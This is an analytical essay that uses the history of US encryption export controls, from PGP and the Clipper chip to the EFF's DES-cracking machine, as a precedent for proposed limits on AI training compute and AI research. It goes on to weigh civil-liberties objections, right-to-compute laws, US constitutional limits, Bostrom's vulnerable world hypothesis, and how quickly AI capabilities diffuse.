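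Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit in the key doubles the work. Governments that wanted to read other people's messages therefore tried to keep keys short.

### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War almost all buyers of encryption equipment were governments or armies, so the State Department classified all of it as a munition. A seller needed a separate licence for each customer, which could take months. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the decisions. Much of this history comes from *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). Diffie and Landau were not neutral, because Whitfield Diffie had co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange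 secret messages without first sharing a key, and both worked for a computer company.

When academics took up cryptography in the 1970s, the NSA first tried to control their research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes several attempts. An NSA employee warned unofficially that a conference talk by Stanford researchers might break export law, but the talk went ahead. The agency imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application and later lifted it. In 1980 it offered to take over all government funding of unclassified cryptography research, but the White House kept a second funder in place. Sole control of funding would have let the NSA review every proposal.

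The NSA ended up with a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it papers before publication. The agency asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council found no sign of lasting harm to research. Diffie and Landau call the attempt to gain legal control over research "a dramatic failure".

Controlling products worked much better. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that Americans could use or import any encryption they liked. But a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to pay for two versions of a program, so many companies sold the weak export version at home too.

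### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the government agreed with a leading maker of encryption software to quickly approve products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. In 1995 two groups broke 40-bit keys from the export version of the Netscape web browser, according to *Encryption and U.S. Law*.

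The limit was too low for businesses, but Diffie and Landau explain that it is unlikely to have pleased the intelligence agencies either. An eavesdropping system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If very few people encrypt, their messages stand out and the agency can store them all, but if many people do, even weakly, it has too much to store and can't tell what matters. The NSA could therefore tolerate a few people using strong encryption, but it needed most people to leave their messages unprotected.

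### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should design it so the government could read messages. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, responded by releasing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He wanted the public to have it before a law could forbid it. In the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, written for a later court case, he says he gave it away "to inoculate the body politic".

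The Independent reported that a friend put the program on the internet and that it soon spread abroad. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegal export. Officers once held him at an airport and questioned him without his lawyer. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. His lawyer, Dubois (1996), thought they might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. He also warned that exporting encryption was still illegal.

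By then, according to Zimmermann, PGP had become the worldwide standard for encrypting email. A conviction could have frightened other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies people already had.

The case also showed how hard it was to define what the government was controlling. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text programmers write, as a book in a typeface that scanners could read. The publisher asked the State Department whether the book needed a licence and got no answer. Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, had asked about the code in a cryptography textbook. Officials let him export the book freely but classified a floppy disk with the same code as a munition. In *Prepared Statement of Philip R. Karn, Jr* (1997), Karn told Congress that the code was already on a website in Italy.

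### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to offer strong encryption that the police could unlock. In 1992 AT&T announced plans for an encrypted telephone for the general market. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that such phones use a government-designed chip called Clipper. Its secret algorithm used 80-bit keys, so trying every key would take about 17 million times as many attempts as with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) that AT&T had planned to use.

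Each chip had its own unlocking key, split into two parts that two separate organisations would hold in escrow. Police with a court order could collect both and decode a suspect's calls. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the programme as voluntary and said the administration was not proposing to ban other encryption, but left open the possibility of later restricting stronger devices by law.

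In February 1994 the government adopted Clipper as a standard, although nearly all the written comments it had received opposed it. AT&T put the chip in its phone, but hardly anyone else wanted it. People who cared enough about privacy to buy an encrypted phone had little reason to choose one the government could unlock, and they could legally choose something else.

### Bernstein and code as speech

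Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about the method, or even instructions in plain English. He sued in 1995, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper.

Bernstein won in the district court, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with him. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence therefore restrained speech before publication, which American courts very rarely allow. Fletcher objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that they faced no deadline once they referred a case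 to the President, and that no court could review their decision. She stressed that her ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something, and that most people who obtained encryption code wanted to use it rather than discuss it. A district judge in Ohio had taken a similar view in another professor's case, so American courts disagreed.

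The courts never settled the question. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew Fletcher's opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without a new ruling. The case against *The Progressive* had also ended without a final ruling.

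### The machine that broke DES

American officials had long pressed companies to use DES or weaker encryption. They maintained that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need several months to decode one DES message. To prove them wrong, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine from an ordinary PC and a large array of custom chips. The machine took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. The chip company Rambus attributes most of that cost to one-time research and design, so a second machine would have been much cheaper.

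In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, testing more than 88 billion keys a second. It had searched about a quarter of the possible keys, and a full search would have taken nine and a half days. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet, was 39 days. EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that six months later the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. EFF published the design only on paper because putting it online might have been a crime.

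In September 1998, two months after EFF's first success, the government relaxed the export rules for 56-bit products.

| Key length | Who allowed it | Time to try every key at the machine's 1998 speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | American export deal, 1992 | About 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | American export rules, September 1998 | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | Agreement among 33 countries for mass-market products, 1998 | 6.6 years |
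| 128 bits | American rules for retail products, January 2000 | About 10^20 years |

### How the controls ended

The government had already made a concession in 1996, when it moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department. It also offered companies two years of easier DES exports if they promised to develop products with key recovery, a new name for escrow. Neither change satisfied the industry. That year a National Research Council panel concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen members held security clearances, so critics could not easily dismiss it as uninformed.

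By 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. In September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they told the government. Some controls remained on products for large communications networks and for foreign governments.

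Free copying undermined the controls but did not end them by itself, since PGP had been available for more than eight years before the rules changed. Foreign competition added to the pressure. A 1997 survey cited by EFF found DES in 281 foreign products. Karn pointed to Tatu Ylönen, a Finn who wrote SSH, a program for connecting securely to distant computers. Perhaps as many as a million people were using it within two years of its release. In June 2000 European governments freed most encryption trade among themselves and with close partners, after reports that an American-led surveillance network was listening to European businesses.

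The growth of internet commerce probably mattered most. Banks and shops needed strong encryption, software companies were losing sales, and Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. Even the armed forces wanted companies to build better security into ordinary software, because custom products were too expensive. The courts never forced officials to change the rules, but officials had good reason to do so before another panel of judges could issue a decision.

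### What the controls achieved

Diffie and Landau oppose the controls but judge that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. In 2000 encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications. They attribute this partly to the controls and partly to the difficulty and cost of adding encryption to large systems.

The rules also weakened products used within the United States. Karn blamed the rules for the poor encryption in the new American digital mobile phones, though he thought industry politics and public apathy had also contributed. The industry had kept the encryption's design secret, partly for fear of breaking export law. When researchers later examined a cipher that protected the phones' control signals, they found a way to break it in minutes or hours on a standard workstation.

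Some of this weakness lasted much longer than the rules. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the short keys once required for export. In an attack the researchers called FREAK, an attacker could trick some browsers into using those keys.

A law requiring manufacturers to sell graphics cards that are bad at training could have a similarly lasting effect, since most people would use the cards as sold.

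### What the precedent is worth to MIRI

Scher and colleagues cite encryption as one precedent for the research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty. They write that the munitions rules prevented wider private development and use of cryptography until 1996. That is partly right about use but much less accurate about development, because academic cryptography grew quickly from the late 1970s despite the NSA's efforts. The controls on products also lasted several years past 1996.

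The case shows that the American government was willing to treat a branch of mathematics as a weapon, but it gives little reason to expect that restricting research would succeed. The controls on products worked better, and they resemble MIRI's limits on chips and training runs more than its research ban.

The NSA had much weaker tools than MIRI proposes. It relied on warnings, occasional secrecy orders and voluntary review, while universities kept hiring cryptographers and the government kept funding them. MIRI's draft would end both the hiring and the funding for banned research. The failure of a voluntary scheme is therefore only modest evidence that a legal ban would fail.

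A legal ban would be harder to defend in court, though. Judge Fletcher wrote that efforts to stop the spread of scientific ideas, as opposed to products, seemed to strike "deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". MIRI's draft would forbid people to publish or teach banned research, and would let an agency change which research is banned as conditions changed. Deadlines and judicial review could address two of Fletcher's objections, but officials' wide discretion would remain a problem. A limit on training compute is easier to defend on her reasoning, because it restricts running a program on a large scale but not publishing its code.

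### Why large training runs are easier to control

Encryption needs so little arithmetic that any home computer can do it, but a large training run needs many expensive chips working for weeks or months. Someone who obtained the code for a frontier training run in 2026 would still need the hardware.

A limit on training is also much harder to get around. A programmer could replace a 40-bit key with a 128-bit one with almost no extra work and make an eavesdropper's job about 3 × 10^26 times harder. A developer who wants to use ten times as much training compute has to buy ten times as many chips or wait ten times as long.

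Foreign suppliers are also less of a threat, at least for now. No single person could make an advanced AI chip the way Ylönen wrote SSH. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced processors at around 90%, although China is developing its own supply chain. If the United States and China both enforced a limit, a developer would have few other places to buy chips.

A 1994 law supports the idea that large companies are easier to control than individuals. In it, Congress gave the government power to make telephone companies build wiretapping into their networks. Diffie and Landau call this a major victory for the government. Clipper became a standard the same year, but hardly anyone used it. The telephone companies were few, well known and already regulated, and owners of large data centres are in much the same position.

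The strength of the coalition behind a limit also matters. In 1998 American negotiators persuaded 33 countries to agree to a 64-bit limit for uncontrolled mass-market products, but each country could decide how to apply the agreement. European governments had largely abandoned it within two years. MIRI's draft has inspections and penalties that the encryption agreement lacked, but it would also depend on large members continuing to think the limit was in their interest.

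### Once home computers are enough

Encryption went through the same change that a falling limit on AI training compute would bring. Zimmermann points out that early computers were rare and expensive, and that governments sent couriers with keys handcuffed to their wrists, so ordinary people could not have used strong encryption even if the law had encouraged it. Cheap computers and public-key cryptography removed both obstacles, and controls that had worked for decades collapsed within about ten years.

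If better methods let a home computer train a dangerous model, controlling the chip supply will no longer help much. The training program would be a text file, as easy to copy as PGP. Customs spent three years investigating the programmer who wrote PGP, and during that time people all over the world could download it.

Home training would still differ from encryption. Encrypting an email takes a fraction of a second, but a home training run might take months and would need a large amount of data, which gives investigators more time to notice it. Far fewer people would want to train a model from scratch than want to keep their messages private, and banks and shops don't need their customers to train one. A ban would therefore face less commercial resistance than the encryption controls did, unless it also restricted graphics cards.

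On the other hand, a ban would have to stop nearly everyone, because even a few thousand people with an efficient training method might be what a halt was meant to prevent. The NSA could tolerate that many people using PGP.

As a result of the earlier fight, strong encryption now comes free with most computers, and someone training a forbidden model could use it to keep investigators from reading the model's files. A government determined to enforce the limit would then have a new reason to demand escrowed keys.

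### A different kind of harm

The Clinton administration argued that encryption would help terrorists and drug dealers hide from the police. These dangers were familiar, but encryption protected most of the people who used it. Controls meant to keep those people safe left them with weak keys, which exposed them to criminals as well as to the police.

Supporters of a halt on AI think a single dangerous model could kill everyone. People who believed that would probably accept stricter controls than they would to preserve wiretaps. They would also give up less than they would under controls on encryption, because few people train large models at home. But nobody has seen such a disaster, and people who thought it unlikely would see restrictions but no benefit.

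A shock does not necessarily revive support for controls either. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new restrictions on encryption. The Bush administration and the rest of Congress did not support him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. Diffie and Landau note that there was no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks. An AI disaster would probably increase support for controls on home computers more if investigators could trace it to a model trained on a small machine.

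American courts would want similar evidence before letting the government stop a publication. The Ninth Circuit noted an exception for publications that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government did not claim that Bernstein's code met that standard. A paper describing a cheap way to train a superintelligence might meet it if judges accepted MIRI's view of the danger, but a paper describing a 20% gain in training efficiency almost certainly would not. Many small gains of that kind could account for much of the progress that would bring a falling limit down to home computers.

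## Civil-liberties objections and the replies

A judge would weigh a restriction on home computing against the evidence of danger in a particular case, but many critics think governments should not have this kind of power over computers at all, or that nobody could be trusted with it. The AI Futures Project proposes controls on data centres, and MIRI proposes controls on data centres and research, so some of the objections apply to their plans as written. Others apply only if a falling limit reaches people's homes.

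### Watching general-purpose machines

The privacy objection is that chips, unlike uranium, are general-purpose tools, so inspectors checking for forbidden training would have to learn something about how people use their chips for everything else. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) doubts that a pause would work and warns that an effective one would mean "systematic surveillance and control" of computing and communications worldwide.

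Scott Alexander thinks such critics confuse regulating an industry with watching the public. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he compares Plan A's rules with those for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in the United States. Factories and pharmacies must register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also keep their stock secure. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms and occasional severe shortages, but most people never notice the system. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the middle of American industries, ranked by strictness of regulation, to the 95th percentile.

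The comparison works well for factories and data centres but badly for homes, because medicine controls also apply to the people who buy the drugs. Alexander mentions that pharmacies record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Possessing these drugs without a prescription is also a crime. Equivalent controls on gaming cards would mean an official record of every buyer and a penalty for unauthorised ownership. Alexander's example of a rule with terrible side effects is the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. Police resorted to these methods because people keep and use drugs in private, and forbidden training at home would present the same difficulty.

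Alexander's claim that nobody would need a licence for a laptop is accurate for Plan A as long as a single laptop or gaming PC can't train a dangerous model.

The privacy objection has some force even against data-centre controls, since the emails, photos and medical records of people who own no AI chips pass through data centres. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, but hope that tamper-resistant devices built into the chips could later make many inspections unnecessary. An inspector who only needs to distinguish training from inference has no reason to read personal data, but the public would have to trust inspectors not to do so.

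Alexander replies that companies already monitor their users much more closely. After a shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. Plan A would forbid companies from keeping consumers' chats, so people who use AI through a website might have more privacy than they do now. But as one of his readers pointed out, existing surveillance is a poor argument for adding more.

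### Who would hold the power

Whoever decided how the world may use its fastest chips would be very powerful. Critics fear that leaders could use that control to stay in office permanently, especially if a treaty came into force while democracies were weakening. A former US government adviser on chip exports thinks the result could be worse than no future, because it might involve vast suffering and an irreversible loss of liberty.

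Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse parts of their draft, including the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They reply that carrying on as now is far riskier. They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence, with little public oversight. A halt would prevent this and leave time to set up better institutions. To reduce abuse, they suggest shared control between countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

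This reply should appeal most to people who think someone could control a superintelligence, because they could reasonably support a halt for the sake of liberty alone. MIRI expects a superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, including its owners. For anyone who shares that view, the risk of extinction already justifies a halt, and the danger of a corporate dictatorship adds little to the case. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon have no reason to accept either argument.

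Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power, now works at Anthropic but writes for himself on this subject. In *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* (2026), he counts the concentration of power among his main worries about slowing AI down. He is fairly relaxed about regulators within one country, because a body like the Federal Aviation Administration can judge whether an aircraft is safe without building any. Rival countries have no such neutral regulator, so the body that approved AI projects could end up controlling the AI as well. He worries most about plans in which one country or alliance, even a democratic one, enforces the rules through overwhelming military power.

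MIRI's draft avoids some of this danger. It includes no joint AI project during the halt, and it gives the United States and China a veto each, which makes it hard for either to use the new agency against the other. The veto would not protect dissidents in either country, because national authorities would enforce many of the rules, and a government could harass its critics by accusing them of forbidden research.

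Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, opposed proposals to license the developers of the most capable models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access to such models, while everyone else would get limited access or none. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and leave people free to develop and share models, partly so that society could use them to defend itself.

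Howard's argument is stronger against licensing than against a complete halt, because a halt would require the privileged organisations to stop too. It applies to Plan A, which would let companies keep building better models but stop them from releasing the parameters. It would also apply to MIRI's draft if the coalition allowed many exceptions. However, letting society defend itself works only if society can still respond after the first serious accident or attack, and supporters of a halt think a superintelligence might leave it unable to do so.

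### From data centres to homes

Neither MIRI nor the AI Futures Project proposes to monitor what people do on home computers, but critics expect governments to start doing so. In the discussion of *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*, one critic predicted that monitoring data centres would fail once people could train models over the internet, and that the proposals would then "simply become more invasive". The critic also doubted that governments would choose the most private method of monitoring, even if engineers could develop it.

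A falling limit would extend officials' control even if they didn't want more of it, though people who warn about creeping powers usually assume they do. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell threefold a year, and officials lowered MIRI's cluster limit only enough to hold AI's abilities constant, the limit would cover a good gaming PC in 3.5 to 4.6 years.

Carlsmith accepts that compute limits might have to tighten over time. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing a catastrophe this way for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer. If the limit fell at the threefold rate, those few years could end about when it reached home computers. His plan avoids most of the objection because it is short, while MIRI wants a halt that could last decades.

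MIRI's enforcement timetable gives "Never" as the date for registering a single H100, which is the best evidence that MIRI does not want to monitor homes. But the draft lets officials change the size of a covered cluster without a new treaty, so their successors could reconsider. A stronger safeguard would be to fix a minimum of one H100-equivalent that only a formal amendment could lower. A limit that started at sixteen H100-equivalents and fell threefold a year would reach this minimum in about two and a half years. After that, the coalition would have to accept more capable models or depend entirely on its ban on research.

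Another reply, from Alexander, is that governments can postpone restrictions on consumer hardware until they know whether they need them. He puts that decision in the mid-2030s, which assumes that a dangerous training run would need a large share of the world's phones and computers. If better methods made one computer enough, taxes and production caps would no longer help. Governments would have to find out what owners were doing with their computers or accept the risk.

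One of Alexander's readers, who builds powerful desktop computers, would support controls only on hardware that nobody could feasibly run at home from an ordinary power socket. The reader also wanted the threshold to rise as home computers improved. Supporters of a falling limit cannot promise that, because their threshold drops over time.

### Watching researchers

Of the measures in MIRI's present draft, the ban on research comes closest to surveillance of individuals, and it would start long before the compute limit reached home computers. Carlsmith thinks a committed government could deter most forbidden research within its own borders, but that it would be much harder for governments to become highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing such research. He writes that the surveillance needed for that confidence "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself", and is much scarier than the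 surveillance needed to monitor chips.

A reviewer of the AI Futures Project's work reached a similar conclusion about Plan S, a near-total pause that the group considers the most promising alternative to Plan A. In Plan S, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. The reviewer did not believe a taboo would be enough and expected such a slowdown to require massive, intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance. The line between permitted and forbidden research would be much less clear than for cloning, so authorities would have many more disputes to settle. The reviewer also expected only a modest period when AI would be good enough to enforce the ban but not yet so advanced that the ban came too late.

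If watching researchers closely slowed progress to a tenth of its historical rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 1.12-fold a year. MIRI's 10^24 ban would then take about 50 years to reach home computers, assuming they got no faster, so governments could put off watching everyone else for decades. MIRI's version would monitor tens of thousands of specialists, mostly through interviews, audits and whistleblowers. But tens of millions of people know the basics of AI, and a government that wanted near-certainty would have to watch many of them too.

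The less secret research a coalition tolerated, the more intrusive the ban would become. MIRI's argument that a single superintelligence could kill everyone gives governments a reason to tolerate very little.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to protect private computing by statute. Montana's governor signed such a law on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press's *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a right to compute.

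Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets the government restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act bases this right on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. It defines computational resources to include almost anything that processes information, including hardware, networks, algorithms and cryptography. An interest is compelling only if it is of the highest order and the government can't achieve it by less restrictive means.

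NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, calls this strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws that restrict basic rights. A limit on training might still pass this test. Preventing human extinction is as compelling an interest as a government could have, and the act's preamble mentions industry leaders' own concerns about powerful computing. The argument in court would be about whether the limit is necessary, because a state that banned fast gaming cards would have to demonstrate the danger and show that no milder rule would work.

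The act's protection for "lawful purposes" also leaves a gap. If a state made large training runs a crime, prosecutors could argue that such training was no longer a lawful purpose. Judges would probably be reluctant to let legislators avoid the test this way, but the text does not settle the matter.

A more serious obstacle to using the act to block a global halt is that it binds only state and local government. It expressly leaves federal law alone, so Congress could override it. The act might still make enforcement harder. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not order local police to run background checks on handgun buyers for a federal programme. Federal inspectors could inspect data centres without local help, but they could hardly visit millions of homes.

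New Hampshire would have been the second state with such a law, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. The text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) shows that the state's bill also relied on its constitutional right to privacy. The bill reached the state Senate. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it went to interim study and did not become law. A proposed constitutional amendment would have provided that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". The House rejected it in January 2026, according to LegiList's *CACR 6*.

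The campaign for right-to-compute laws has mostly targeted ordinary AI regulation. ALEC Action complained that states had considered more than 2,000 bills on AI and related technologies. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026) presented the bill as a way for innovators to challenge burdensome rules. But this coalition of technology companies and libertarian groups would probably also oppose a limit on home computers, and it already has a legal test to propose.

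### What the US Constitution protects

The federal Constitution is a more serious obstacle because Congress can't override it with a law or a treaty, and it would constrain MIRI's ban on research from the first day. The First Amendment protects publishing and teaching. Judge Fletcher's reasoning about encryption code, though later withdrawn, shows how a court might treat a rule requiring a licence to publish scientific ideas.

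A tax on computers raises a smaller problem. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because it singled out the press. A tax on all fast computers would be less open to that objection.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects homes much more strongly than data centres. The Supreme Court has let inspectors enter some closely regulated businesses, such as junkyards that dismantle cars, without a warrant. It keeps the list of such businesses short, but Congress could also require data-centre owners to accept inspections in return for a licence. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had pointed a heat sensor at a house from the street to look for lamps used to grow cannabis. The court ruled that this was a search and needed a warrant. The same rule would probably apply to using a heat sensor to detect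 a graphics card running in a home.

Electricity readings are a harder case. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when its smart meters recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings reveal what happens inside the home. The court found the search reasonable because the city was running its electricity grid rather than looking for criminals, but warned that it might decide differently if police had easy access to the data. A government using such readings to look for illegal training runs would have a weaker case than the city did.

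Home inspections may still be possible despite these objections. Since *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), housing inspectors have been able to get a warrant based on conditions in a whole area, without suspecting a particular household. Officials might seek similar warrants to check homes for graphics cards, though judges would probably be stricter if the aim was to find evidence of a crime.

Property rights offer less certain protection. The government normally has to pay when it takes people's belongings for public use, but it can often ban an item without paying. In 2018 it told owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire faster, to destroy them or hand them in without compensation. The Supreme Court threw out the rule in 2024, but only because the existing law on machine guns did not cover bump stocks.

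The court also tries to avoid applying laws that implement treaties to private, local conduct. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle, car and mailbox. The justices ruled that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime. If Congress wanted a treaty on AI to cover home computers, it would have to say so clearly, and voters would know what they were being asked to accept.

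### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Suppose someone discovered how to train a dangerous AI on an ordinary PC. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored a similar situation by asking what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A ban on physics would only delay the discovery, and no government could remove every piece of glass. He thought cities would be destroyed until governments watched people closely enough to prevent the attacks.

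Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping dangerous individuals or settling conflicts with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

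Bostrom argues that punishment would not be enough to prevent mass destruction if it became easy, because plausibly more than one person in a million can't be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. To show what adequate policing might look like, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that if the tags cost $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1% of world output. Encryption would not protect anyone, since the cameras could see what people typed.

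He also argues against waiting, because such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Governments could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but he acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to turn the key. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system would be a partial safeguard.

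Bostrom presents all this as one reason for stronger surveillance, and explicitly declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the dangers of despotism and conformity, but readers often take it as a plan. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises Bostrom, made this point, and its author admitted having been a little sloppy about it.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection works better against Bostrom's imaginary bombs than against AI, because somebody training a powerful model at home might only want to make money or satisfy their curiosity, and could cause a disaster by accident. The paper also questions the assumption that technology will keep developing. MIRI's proposed ban on research rests on a similar hope, that people can choose not to make the dangerous discovery.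 Another objection is that harsh policing could radicalise people and so create more of the attackers it was meant to stop.

Bostrom's argument gives little support to surveillance of the public while dangerous training still requires a data centre. He considers restricting materials and equipment a great way to handle some threats, and this fails only when the ingredients are available everywhere. A home training run would also be much slower than his hypothetical bomb, so the authorities would need to know what fast computers were doing but would not have to watch everyone in real time.

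Public support would be harder to win than in his example. He expects that after losing a few great cities, people would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Before any AI disaster, far fewer people would accept even searches of innocent people. In the earlier example of a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, investigators would pursue about 1,100 innocent owners for every violator they found.

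Constitutional rights would not excuse a country from taking part. Bostrom writes that if a single attack could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would resemble a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists, even if it were otherwise well governed. Under current case law, the United States might well be in that position.

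## Treating the halt as temporary and preparing defences

A government that couldn't monitor home computers, or didn't want to, could use a halt to prepare for when people can train dangerous models on them. The time it had to prepare would depend on how fast an ability spreads after somebody first achieves it. Preparing would help only if there is a workable defence against that ability.

### How abilities spread

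Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this spread with a simple model. If a developer spends an amount of money i on training, the performance p of the resulting AI is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts money into arithmetic operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so both functions rise over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less every year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance every year, which they call the performance effect.

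Suppose a model has to reach a certain level of performance before it can break into the computers that run a power grid. At first nobody can afford to train one. After some years of progress, the company with the largest budget can. A smaller company follows later, and eventually so does an individual, but by then the first company's models are well past that level.

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the leader's discovery and its spread to malicious or careless people the critical period. Governments can learn from the leader what is coming, and can use the leader's better models to prepare for it. The length of the warning is roughly

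years of warning = log(leader's compute / follower's compute) / log g

where g is the yearly fall in the compute needed. The table applies this to an ability that first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that nobody's chips get faster, and uses MIRI's estimate that 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars.

| Follower | Compute available | Warning at 3× a year | At 10× | At 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
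| $10 million budget | 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
| $100,000 budget | 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| One home computer for a year | Just under 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 9.3 years | 4.4 years | 3.4 years |

The higher rates are probably more realistic here, because the followers are reproducing something that already exists.

### What shortens the warning

All of these figures apply only if people have to train the model themselves. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, or someone steals them, anyone with enough hardware to run the model gets its abilities immediately. Models that fit on one gaming card have recently trailed the best closed models by six to twelve months on public tests, much less than the three to nine years in the table.

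Developers may also fail to notice what their model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may be discovered only after the public has access to the model, in which case most of the warning period will have passed.

Some dangerous models may never need much compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP in 2020, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used that year. A fairly fast home computer could do that much computation in ten days. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a special reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times what AlphaFold used. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, concedes that a threshold for such specialised models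 might eventually have to be set impractically low.

The leader's advantage can shrink even if abilities spread no faster. On some tasks, a better model is no more useful past a certain level of ability, so everyone else catches up. The advantage also shrinks if the leading companies slow down to work on safety.

A halt deliberately stops the performance effect for the leading developers, but the access effect continues for as long as methods and chips improve. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause would probably be effective only while few developers have models with the dangerous ability. They expect that more and more people would become able to train such models during a long pause, and doubt that even strict oversight of compute could fully prevent this.

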